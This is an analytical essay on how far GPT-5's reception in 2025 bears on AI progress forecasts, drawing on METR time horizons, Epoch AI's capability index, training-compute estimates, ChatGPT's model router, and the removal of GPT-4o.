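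### Epoch AI's cross-benchmark measures

Time horizons come from one organisation's tasks, so they are worth checking against measures that draw on many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so a hard test can distinguish between strong models that have all reached the top of an easier one. This avoids the ceiling problem in New Scientist's MMLU comparison, but the scores have no natural unit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150, but these are reference points for the scale, and the 20-point difference cannot be converted into hours or any other familiar unit.

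The index is more useful for comparing rates. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures: the index, METR's time horizons on TH1.1, a set of mathematics benchmarks, and the coding benchmark WeirdML. Epoch AI then tested how well each curve predicted results it had held back. On the first three measures, progress had clearly sped up compared with a straight line from 2023. Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, described this progress best. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast.

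OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so the jump was almost a year old when GPT-5 launched. Both o3 and GPT-5 are on the faster line, and nobody should have expected a second jump between them unless they thought OpenAI had found something as important as step-by-step reasoning. A reviewer who wanted GPT-5 to feel as new as the first reasoning models was expecting a break from the trend. However, the analysis dates from April 2026 and includes later models, so it supports GPT-5's place on a fast trend but doesn't test GPT-5 in particular.

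WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The benchmark also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

Epoch AI also compared whole generations of models. In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), it reported that GPT-4 and GPT-5 both greatly outperformed their direct predecessors, and it attributed the disappointment in August more to how often companies were releasing models than to a slowdown. This is good evidence against the claim that GPT-5 broke the pattern of large improvements between numbered versions. But the comparison covers the 29 months since GPT-4, so a slowdown in the last four would barely affect it, which makes it weak evidence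 about the summer of 2025. The acceleration study addresses release frequency more directly. In one version, Epoch AI filled in the days between releases so that a burst of small updates would not look like faster progress, and the study's main conclusions held.

### Too few long tasks

*How to game the METR plot* counted 14 tasks in TH1 that take a person between one and four hours. GPT-5's horizon was in the middle of that range, as were those of most other leading models of 2025. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes can lengthen a horizon considerably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours but none of the six that take two to four hours, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. The critique suggested that Anthropic might have avoided training the model for cybersecurity, in which case those failures would reflect company policy rather than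 task length.

METR researchers largely accept this. One who co-wrote the original paper replied that the small number of tasks was near the top of their own list of reasons why people read too much into time horizons. But they do not think it undermines the trend. METR fits the curve to a model's results on tasks of every length, so the horizon does not depend on those 14 tasks alone. Another METR researcher replaced the logistic curve with a cruder one and still found exponential growth. A commenter who used only the tasks near each model's horizon got wider intervals but a similar overall trend.

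The critic also pointed out that METR's task topics are public, so a company could train on similar problems, deliberately or not. About 15% of the tasks themselves are public, and METR found that leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10% for most models. Models are therefore unlikely to have memorised the answers, but this check cannot detect training on similar tasks, which a company selling a coding assistant would do.

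Human times are another weak point. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1 and estimated the rest. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham has noted that if those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how errors in the human times would affect the results. A consistent error as large as the normal differences between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28–47%. Yet doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The post-2023 doubling time fell by about a fifth when METR revised its suite, so the choice of tasks appears to matter more for the trend than the accuracy of the human times.

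Each of these problems was worse for some other model than for GPT-5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered the horizons of the newest models much noisier than those of 2025 models, because they depend on the few very long tasks. METR similarly found that errors in task lengths had little effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

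### Turning scores into hours

Someone inclined to Marcus's view could also argue that the exponential trend comes from the choice of scale. One commenter on the essay pointed out that o3 scored about 66% across METR's tasks and GPT-5 about 70%. Converting the scores to hours turns this gain of about four percentage points into a time horizon about one and a half times as long.

This is partly right, but the scale is not arbitrary. METR's tasks range from seconds to more than a day, and each doubling of length covers a similar share of the suite, so a steady rise in the score produces a steady series of doublings. Whether those doublings mean anything depends on whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by letting the data determine how difficulty rises with human time. Overall, human time predicted difficulty well. Between 2 and 30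 minutes, however, longer tasks were hardly any harder, so moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Both o3 and GPT-5 were above that flat stretch, so it does not distort the comparison between them. It could have distorted the comparison with models from 2024, because many of them were inside it. But when Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated ability without converting it into hours, the result was almost identical to METR's graph after rescaling. So METR's trend seems to track real improvement on these tasks, even where the exact number of minutes is doubtful.

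### Software tasks and automatic scoring

METR's tasks are nearly all software work, and transformative AI would have to do much more than that. METR has looked at other fields and found similar exponential trends from very different starting points. Time horizons in mathematics were about as long as in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. GPT-5's two-hour horizon therefore can't be assumed to hold for office work in general. The rate of growth may carry over better than the horizon's length, although Kwa says the method does not work at all for some sets of tasks. In one set of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job, which ought to reflect the hours it takes, did not predict whether models could do it.

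Automatic scoring is the more serious problem. Every task in TH1 has a result that a program can check, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. A program cannot check a business plan, or a judgement about which research project to pursue, in the same way. If AI is improving faster on tasks that a program can check, METR's trend overstates progress on other tasks, and so do the mathematics and programming benchmarks on which Epoch AI found an acceleration.

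Kwa and colleagues tried to test for this. They rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or a situation that changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messy tasks than on equally long tidy ones, but performance improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau. This is METR's best reply, but it is incomplete because a program scored the messy tasks too. When METR had people review an agent's work on real software projects in 2025, the code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed the review. Kwa writes that to avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies have, and that this would be hard.

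If automatic scoring overstates the usefulness of all reasoning models equally, both o3 and GPT-5 were less useful than they looked, but the pace of progress between them is unaffected. If companies relied more heavily on reinforcement learning with each release, the growth from o3 to GPT-5 is partly due to METR using tasks that can be scored automatically. METR's messiness test found no sign of this second effect, though the steady trend on WeirdML is weak evidence for it. For forecasters whose timelines depend on AI doing open-ended work, GPT-5's place on the trend is therefore good evidence about software and considerably weaker evidence about everything else.

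## Whether GPT-5 was an attempt to build the most capable model possible

GPT-5 was near the trend, but what that implies about future progress depends partly on how many resources OpenAI put into the model. If OpenAI had used every chip it had and still gained only modestly on o3, its methods would look close to exhausted. The same gain from a model that was cheap to train would be much weaker evidence of a limit. OpenAI published neither GPT-5's size nor its training cost, so in 2025 outsiders relied on estimates and on Altman's remarks. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released measurements that help check those estimates and remarks.

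### Less training compute than GPT-4.5

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform in a model's final training run. Each numbered GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 broke this pattern and very likely used less than GPT-4.5, a large model OpenAI released in February 2025.

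GPT-5's training compute can only be estimated roughly. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. If the chips ran at a third of their top speed, that is about 2 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI noted that most leading models of the next two and a half years, including o3, used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. If GPT-5 was similar, about 5 × 10^25 operations is a reasonable guess. Another hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would have taken at least 10^27 operations, 20 times the estimate for GPT-5.

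OpenAI could economise because *post-training*, the later stage that teaches a model to reason and carry out tasks, had become more effective. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found techniques that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, which uses round numbers, GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training gives equal performance with only $20 million of pretraining, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. At the original prices, tripling post-training costs an extra $4 million, compared with $400 million for tripling pretraining, so a company that expects similar gains from either will start with post-training.

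The real figures were probably different. Epoch AI thought GPT-4.5 had cost slightly less than Grok 4, which it put at around $500 million. Its estimate of a tenfold saving is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks. The definition of training compute is also debatable, because it is unclear whether a model's total should include the compute of a larger model used to write its training material.

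The saving in compute also applies only to the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Once experiments are included, developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5.

GPT-5 was a better model than GPT-4.5 despite its smaller training run. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5's lead on its capabilities index equals about a year of average progress among leading models, although OpenAI released the two just over five months apart. This comparison overstates the pace of progress, because GPT-4.5 did not reason step by step and was already behind the best reasoning models when it came out.

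OpenAI's own measurements later supported the view that GPT-5 was not a leap in pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the *pretraining loss* of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, except for GPT-4.5, the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the loss curve was a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. But the curve agrees with an estimate that Epoch AI had made 14 months earlier from separate evidence.

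### Time, data and chips

The low cost of post-training does not explain why OpenAI didn't apply it to GPT-4.5, a model it already had. Epoch AI attributes this mostly to time constraints. Reinforcement learning involves huge numbers of practice tasks, and a larger model takes longer and costs more to run on each. Developers also need time to run many experiments to find out what works, and to design and collect high-quality practice material.

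OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI pushed post-training on a smaller model as far as it could before August. If so, GPT-5 was close to the best reasoning model OpenAI could finish by then, though it was far from the largest model it could train.

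A training run of 10^27 operations was barely feasible in 2025. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models) at the start of the year. The run would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months. By one estimate, 44% of OpenAI's compute went to answering users. That leaves the equivalent of about 280,000 GPUs for all training and experiments, so the run would have taken more than 70% of them. Josh You said that tying up so many chips "would be pretty irresponsible".

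Using exactly 100 times GPT-4's compute would have been harder still. By You's figures, it would have taken some 800,000 of the newer H100 chips running for months, more than OpenAI's entire stock. Probably only xAI's site in Memphis was large enough to do the job alone, so OpenAI would also have had to connect several data centres, which is less efficient. Increasing compute a hundredfold every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considered unrealistic. Nobody who had done this calculation in early 2025 should have expected GPT-5 to be as large an advance over GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.

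### The cost of running GPT-5

Altman explained the decision differently. In a remark from the weeks after the launch, quoted by Mowshowitz, he said OpenAI had a "big GPU crunch". It could have made another giant model, he said, but it would have had to disappoint the many people who wanted to use it. So it tried to make a smart, useful model while keeping down the cost of inference, or running the model for users.

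GPT-5's efficiency fits this account, since it outperformed o3 while producing far fewer tokens. But Epoch AI was unsure how much serving costs had mattered. OpenAI could have trained a large model and then *distilled* it by training a smaller model to imitate it. The smaller model would have been faster and cheaper to run, so serving costs alone don't explain why OpenAI avoided a larger pretraining run.

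If serving costs were the main constraint, OpenAI may have had a much better model that it couldn't afford to offer, and a forecast based on GPT-5 would underestimate what OpenAI's methods could do. If the main constraint was time or training material, there may have been no such model, and GPT-5 would be a fair sample of what OpenAI could achieve in August 2025. Both constraints probably played a part, because the same chips serve users and run experiments. But Altman was defending an unpopular product, so he had an obvious reason to prefer the serving-cost explanation, which implies that OpenAI could have done better.

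### Stronger models that OpenAI had not released

Altman went further at a dinner with reporters a week after the launch, saying that OpenAI had "better models" but not the capacity to offer them, according to Howays' *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Launch Turns Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Vision*. Without other evidence, nobody outside OpenAI could check this claim.

The best public evidence that GPT-5 was not an attempt to build the most capable model possible came before the launch. On 19 July 2025, almost three weeks earlier, OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Alexander Wei, one of the researchers responsible, said that GPT-5 would be out soon, but that OpenAI did not plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months. GPT-5 would therefore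 not be OpenAI's strongest system, at least in mathematics.

It is less clear how far that model was ahead of GPT-5 at anything else. Olympiad problems are short, self-contained and unlike most paid work. AI companies also usually have better models in-house than the ones they sell. In late 2026, for example, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its best public model scored 179.4, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on data Anthropic had published. A forecaster who extrapolates from public releases has already allowed for a normal gap. GPT-5 would understate OpenAI's progress only if the gap in August 2025 was unusually large, and no published figures show whether it was.

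Mowshowitz argues that a company with an exceptional coding and research model, and no trouble raising money, might not want to rush its release, because competitors could learn from it and use it in their own work. This is plausible, but the same argument could be used to excuse any disappointing launch. The Olympiad model is better evidence than speculation about secret systems, because OpenAI announced a specific result before anyone had reason to make excuses for GPT-5.

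### Marcus's argument about scaling

Marcus told the Financial Times that GPT-5 was the "central icon of the entire scaling approach to get to AGI" and that it hadn't worked. The name had come to stand for scaling, as he said, and OpenAI had encouraged that. But if scaling means larger pretraining runs, GPT-5's modest results can't show that larger runs no longer improve models, because GPT-5 came from a smaller one.

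GPT-4.5 is much better evidence for Marcus's view. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built it as an attempt at GPT-5, and it used far more compute than OpenAI's earlier models, but reviewers were disappointed. Josh You told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic, and saw this as "a big disaster". xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but it was not far ahead of GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth also used an unusual amount of compute and did not clearly outperform the best rival models. These three models are good evidence that in 2025 a company couldn't get a decisive lead from a bigger training run.

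They don't show that bigger training runs had stopped producing better models. The next table combines OpenAI's pretraining losses on its own code with scores on Anthropic's capability index. 机器之心 reports both sets of figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

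GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o at predicting text. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, so GPT-4.5's advantage of 0.028 was worth more than a year of progress at that rate. It also scored 10 points higher on the capability index. But o1 and o3 scored 15.5 and 22 points above GPT-4o with almost no improvement in pretraining. GPT-4.5 looked poor mainly because OpenAI had found something that worked better and cost less. (The comparison is approximate, because the models differed in more than size and OpenAI's models ran at their public settings.)

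Marcus was therefore right that "pure scaling" was not the best way to improve models in 2025. But his conclusion about AGI does not follow, because companies had already moved on to combining pretraining with reinforcement learning. GPT-5 is a test of that combination. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI pushed the combination as far as the deadline allowed. The result was close to the long-run trend in task length, without the jump that Greenblatt had thought possible. GPT-4.5's disappointing performance had been public since February, so anyone who changed their mind because of that model could have done so six months before GPT-5's launch.

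The economics of post-training offered a better argument for slower progress. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. After that, tripling post-training would cost nearly as much as tripling the entire run, and the savings that made GPT-5 so cheap would be gone. Epoch AI thought growth at this rate probably couldn't last much more than a year.

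Epoch AI expected developers to return to larger training runs, and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, though it thought a shortage of good training data or practice tasks might prevent this. A forecaster who expected such a shortage had a reason for longer timelines, regardless of how reviewers received GPT-5.

### Inferring OpenAI's beliefs from its choices

OpenAI knows more than any outsider about what larger training runs achieve, so its decision not to attempt one may be evidence for longer timelines. If it had expected enormous returns from scale, or AGI within a few years, it might have accepted some unhappy customers and used most of its chips for the largest run it could manage. Instead it built a model it could afford to serve to hundreds of millions of people. The fact that GPT-5 used less compute doesn't rebut this argument, because it is one of the argument's premises.

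One commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes thought OpenAI was becoming a consumer company, which seemed inconsistent with expecting AGI or large-scale replacement of workers within five years. The commenter thought Anthropic was behaving as if it did expect AGI soon. The Financial Times quoted the Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor, who said AI companies were "slowly coming to terms" with building infrastructure for products. Altman had said that chatbots like ChatGPT were "not going to get much better".

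But OpenAI's choice of a smaller model shows only that it preferred this to the other options it had. A training run of 10^27 operations would have stopped most of its other research for three months. The more realistic alternative was to spend longer post-training GPT-4.5. By deciding against that, OpenAI showed that it expected more from a smaller model in the short term, but it could still have expected a great deal from larger models later. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, similarly wrote that pretraining was not dead and was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up", as Transformer reports. He meant that the cheap gains from reasoning had to run out before larger pretraining runs would again be worth the money.

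Mowshowitz also rejects the idea that a company must choose between selling products and pursuing AGI. Revenue pays for research, and he sees no reason why profitable AI would make AGI less likely. He notes that Altman went on to say that AI models were "still getting better at a rapid rate". He takes Altman to mean that casual chat has little room left for improvement, because a simple question often has a correct answer that even a much smarter model could only repeat. This is the natural reading of the two remarks together, and it makes the shorter quotation much weaker evidence.

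OpenAI's spending does not suggest that it had given up on scaling. Altman predicted that the company would spend trillions of dollars on data centres (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). He said it was "very rational for us to keep investing right now" (Insurance Journal, 2025, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Expects to Spend ‘Trillions’ on Infrastructure*). He also expected the next big model to arrive faster than its predecessors (Axios, 2025, *Sam Altman*).

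These predictions did not commit him to anything, but large contracts soon followed. By that autumn, when Stratechery published *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, OpenAI had announced projects with partners including Nvidia, AMD, Samsung and Oracle. Spending on compute has continued to grow since then, about tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

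Still, a company doesn't have to believe in AGI to build data centres. Altman told the same group of reporters that most of what OpenAI was building was for inference (recorded in Willison, 2025). A company that expected a billion customers and no AGI would need those data centres too. Altman also said that OpenAI was profitable on inference and would be "a very profitable company" if it didn't pay for training. This second remark is more informative, because it means OpenAI was giving up large profits to train new models. It must have expected something substantial in return, though that might have been better products rather than AGI.

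The remaining argument is fairly weak evidence for longer timelines. OpenAI's choices make it unlikely that its leaders thought, in early 2025, that one enormous training run would produce AGI by itself. Few forecasters with short timelines had assumed it would. A company's beliefs are also evidence only to the extent that they are well informed. xAI, for example, acted as if it had great faith in scale but gained no clear lead from it.

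### Kaplan's evidence on compute and capability

The discussion so far has used training compute to measure how hard OpenAI tried, but data from Anthropic suggest that it is a poor measure. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI's loss curve by publishing Anthropic's own in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new records. That limit is about twice the rough figure for GPT-5 and a tenth of what a hundredfold increase would have required.

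Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 operations. His data also show that capabilities can improve a lot after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 respectively on the capability index.

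The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, might have used more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic also had a position to defend. Kaplan was arguing against basing limits on AI development mainly on pretraining loss, and Anthropic had been campaigning since June for regulators to lower the compute threshold at which safety rules apply. Neither point gives much reason to doubt the figures, which Anthropic was best placed to know.

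Kaplan's evidence weakens Marcus's argument, because many of the strong models of 2026 did not need the huge training run that GPT-5 was supposed to represent. But it also weakens the popular defence that GPT-5 was held back by its modest training run. If runs of under 10^26 operations were enough for record-setting models a year later, GPT-5 could have been much better with the compute it had, but OpenAI did not yet know how to get more out of it. GPT-5 was therefore a fairly good test of OpenAI's algorithms in the summer of 2025, and forecasters can't dismiss it just because its training run was small. However, a single model can't show how quickly those algorithms were improving.

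Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. OpenAI followed the approach Kaplan describes when it raised its research spending while shrinking its final training run.

Pretraining eventually started to improve again. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. This supports McGrew and others who had described a pause. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, also takes the curve as evidence that pretraining had not reached its limit. But he would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, because OpenAI's chart shows only dates. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better algorithms or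 data. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also notes that METR found no equivalent acceleration in measures of capability.

In 2025, Josh You did not expect a pretraining run of 10^27 operations before 2027. In December 2026, Nesov guessed that Anthropic's next large run, postponed until January, would use about 1.5 × 10^27. If he is right, Anthropic, at least, had still not tried the hundredfold increase over GPT-4 that many people thought they were judging in August 2025.

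## How the router, the name and earlier releases affected impressions

Few ChatGPT users knew how much compute OpenAI had spent on GPT-5. Users judged it by the answers they got, and the quality of those answers depended on which model in the family had produced them. Their impressions also depended on which earlier models they had used and what they expected from the name.

### How the router chose a model

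Before August 2025, ChatGPT users picked from a menu of models that Altman called a "very confusing mess". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI promised to replace it with "one unified system" that gave "the best answer, every time". According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a router chose a model based on the conversation's type and complexity, whether it needed tools, and whether the user asked for more thought, for example by writing "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on data about when users switched models by hand, which answers they preferred and how often the answers were correct. It planned to merge the models into one later.

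The system card treats the fast model as the successor to GPT-4o and GPT-5-Thinking as the successor to o3. The second pair improved more on factual errors:

| Measure | Fast model compared with GPT-4o | GPT-5-Thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a major factual error, on typical ChatGPT requests | 44% fewer | 78% fewer |
| Share of factual claims that contain an error, same requests | 26% lower | 65% lower |
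| Short factual questions answered correctly, without web search | 46%, up from 44% | 55%, up from 54% |

A ChatGPT user could also move between the two columns. If someone had relied on o3 and the router now sent their question to the fast model, they went from a model that got 54% of the short factual questions right to one that got 46%. ChatGPT had become worse for that person, although OpenAI's best model had improved.

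### What went wrong at launch

On 8 August, Altman wrote that the router, which he called the "autoswitcher", had been down for much of the previous day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". He added that OpenAI was changing how the router chose models so that people would get the right one more often. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5s Are Alive* collects these posts and many early reactions.

The outage could have spoiled first impressions, but it can't explain what people thought two weeks later, or every complaint from the first day. One user complained of terrible results "even when I set it to Thinking", and an OpenAI employee who posts as roon blamed the router, though that setting should have bypassed it. Some people who wanted to try GPT-5 that day did not have it yet. A day after the launch, a writer at 9to5Mac had GPT-5 in ChatGPT on their iPhone, but the Mac and web versions still ran GPT-4o.

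A working router could still choose badly. Roon said that only GPT-5-Thinking had the real improvements in writing, that ChatGPT did not always switch to it, and that people should select it themselves. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois whose lab studies routing, suspected the router of sending parts of one request to different models, which would produce small contradictions, though he could not confirm this. He also said a good router could be as hard to build as Amazon's recommendation system, which took years.

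On 12 August OpenAI gave users back some control by adding "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" settings, iAfrica reported. In December it stopped automatically switching free users to a reasoning model and made the fast version of GPT-5.2 their default, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*.

### Who reached GPT-5-Thinking

Access to the reasoning model depended on what users paid. Neowin's *GPT-5 upgrade sparks backlash from ChatGPT Plus users over new usage limits* lists the limits at launch. Free users could select GPT-5-Thinking for one message a day, subscribers to the $20 Plus plan for 200 messages a week, and subscribers to the $200 Pro plan without limit. Messages that the router sent to GPT-5-Thinking did not count toward these limits. After protests, OpenAI doubled the Plus limit and then raised it to 3,000 messages a week.

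Within days of the launch, Altman published figures on how many people used a reasoning model on a given day. The share had risen from under 1% to 7% of free users, and from 7% to 24% of Plus subscribers. The share who tried one at some point that month must have been higher, but most people probably judged GPT-5 largely by the fast model.

In its later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR calls its August test the "GPT-5-Thinking evaluation", so the time horizon of over two hours that it measured is for the reasoning model. This result is compatible with most users' disappointment because the two mostly concern different models.

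Mowshowitz considered GPT-5-Thinking a substantial upgrade over o3, and GPT-5 pro a substantial upgrade over o3-pro. He thought the fast model was not much better than GPT-4o apart from its personality, and that the automatic mode was a poor product for paying users. The first two verdicts are the most relevant to forecasting how close AI is to automating research, while the other two are more relevant to how much ordinary office workers would gain from ChatGPT that autumn.

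The router can also be blamed for poor results without evidence. The Financial Times reported that Kapoor and colleagues had found GPT-5 mid-tier across a range of tasks, though quick and cheap. Mowshowitz replied that they were talking about the automatic mode, but he gave no evidence for this. Researchers usually run large sets of tests through the programming interface, which had no router. A reader would need to know which version they tested, and how much reasoning they allowed, before dismissing the finding.

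Some critics took the router as a sign that progress in single models was slowing. Jiaxuan You thought routing was attractive because single models were reaching a plateau. Aiden Chaoyang He, a co-founder of the AI company TensorOpera, wrote that OpenAI had resorted to a router because it could not train a "super-large model". But sending easy questions to a cheap model saves money however good the best model is. GPT-5-Thinking also got its test scores without the router, so the router is weak evidence about whether single models were still improving.

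### The removal and return of GPT-4o

When an account received GPT-5, it lost the older models without notice. Existing conversations with GPT-4o reopened in GPT-5, and those with o3 reopened in GPT-5-Thinking, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2025). On 8 August, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. Four days later, he said it was available to all paying users by default and that OpenAI would give plenty of notice before removing it again. Free users did not get it back. OpenAI later set 13 February 2026 as the date for retiring both GPT-4o and GPT-5 from ChatGPT, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026).

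OpenAI deliberately made GPT-5 less sycophantic, and the sycophancy was part of what people missed. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. Most evaluators would count this change as an improvement, but it made the reception worse. Mowshowitz thought the colder tone explained much of the early anger on Reddit. A person who liked the old warmth could reasonably prefer GPT-4o, but that preference is not evidence that GPT-5 was less capable.

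Removing the older models from ChatGPT also made fair comparison harder. For the first few days, most people could not ask the old and new models the same question, so they had to compare GPT-5 with their memory of GPT-4o or o3.

### Most of the gain had already arrived

METR's TH1.1 estimates show how much each OpenAI release contributed to the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Growth in the table is on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling of the time horizon counts equally.

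| Model | Release | Time horizon | Increase over the model above | Share of growth since GPT-4 | Share of time since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | | | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 6 minutes | 1.7-fold | 13% | 49% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 38 minutes | 6.3-fold | 45% | 23% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 3.2-fold | 28% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 1.8-fold | 14% | 13% |

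From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 61-fold. The step from o3 was 1.77-fold, and its share of the total is:

log(214 / 121) / log(214 / 3.5) = 0.57 / 4.11 ≈ 14%

Forecasters extrapolate doublings, so the last step's share of the doublings is the relevant one here. On TH1.1, that share is 14%, and the other 86% had arrived by April. The share is 12% on the older suite, TH1. In the extreme case for METR's March 2026 correction, the TH1.1 figure falls to about 9%. Counted in minutes, the last step accounts for 93 of the 210 gained, or 44%.

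The step from o3 to GPT-5 felt small because it took only 113 days. It accounted for 14% of the improvement since GPT-4 and 13% of the time, so its pace was almost exactly average.

Heavy users who sensed a slowdown had some grounds for it, though. The horizon doubled about every 78 days between GPT-4o and o3, and about every 137 days between o3 and GPT-5. The estimates for neighbouring models are too imprecise to put much weight on this difference, but it fits Epoch AI's finding that the first reasoning models brought a one-off jump.

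Obsolete compares whole generations on TH1. The horizon rose about 33-fold in the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, from 9 seconds to 5 minutes, and about 27-fold in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, to 2 hours 17 minutes. It doubled slightly faster in the second period, every 6.1 months on average compared with 6.7 in the first, although Obsolete acknowledges that the smaller total increase suggests a relative slowdown.

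GPT-5's gains reached people differently from GPT-4's. Many early ChatGPT users went straight from GPT-3.5, with a time horizon of 36 seconds, to GPT-4, whose horizon was eight times as long. By 2025 OpenAI's competitors were releasing strong models nearly every month, and reviewers compared GPT-5 with the best of them.

This explanation applies best to reviewers and enthusiasts. Before the launch, only 7% of Plus subscribers used a reasoning model on a given day, so most people had benefited little from o1 or o3. They moved from GPT-4o to a product that mostly gave them the fast model, so the improvement they got was in fact modest. The few free users whom the router sent to GPT-5-Thinking had the opposite experience, since it was the first OpenAI reasoning model many of them could use.

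### Whether OpenAI should have called o3 GPT-5

Several commentators thought OpenAI had given the name GPT-5 to the wrong model. Roon wrote that o3 was such a large improvement over GPT-4 that OpenAI could have called it GPT-5. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* suggested that doing so might have avoided the negative headlines. Obsolete wrote that the name would have seemed more deserved in December 2024, when OpenAI first announced o3's results.

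If OpenAI had given the name GPT-5 to o3, which it released in April 2025, reporters comparing it with GPT-4 would have seen a 35-fold increase in time horizon over 25 months. The August model might then have been called GPT-5.1, and its 1.8-fold improvement would have passed as a routine update. Forecasts of transformative AI should not depend on which names OpenAI chose, because the models, their abilities and their release dates would have been the same.

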